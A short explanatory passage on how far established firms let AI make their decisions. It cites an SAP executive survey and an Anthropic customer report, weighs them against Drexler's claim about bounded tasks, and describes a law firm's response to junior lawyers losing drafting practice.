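Established firms are a better test of competition than an office shop, but there is less direct evidence of how they divide their decisions. Surveys more often cover whether a firm uses AI than which decisions it lets AI make. One exception is a 2025 survey of senior American executives by the software company SAP, in which 44 per cent said they would override a decision they had already planned if AI advised against it, and 38 per cent said they would trust AI to make business decisions for them. SAP sells AI products, and the figures measure what executives said they would do, not how often firms delegate strategy.

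For its report "Working with AI", published in November 2026, Anthropic interviewed 58 of its customers, from dentists' offices to hedge funds. According to HeadTopics' *AI導入事例の多くはコスト削減ではなく生産性の向上と加速によって価値を生み出しており*, 80 of 100 internal applications that customers had built with AI automated manual work, and the other 20 replaced existing software. The customers' examples more often involved doing more work or improving a service than cutting costs.

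These examples are consistent with Drexler's view that firms mostly hand over bounded tasks. They don't test his claim about strategy, because they involve tasks such as automating invoices and don't show who decides which markets to enter. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its customers are unlikely to include firms that tried its products and gave up.

One law firm in the report found a less direct effect on who can make the larger decisions. After AI began writing the first drafts of some documents, junior lawyers had fewer chances to learn by drafting. If this had continued, the firm could have had senior lawyers with the authority to reject a draft but too little experience to know when to. The firm responded by having junior and senior lawyers correct the AI's drafts together.
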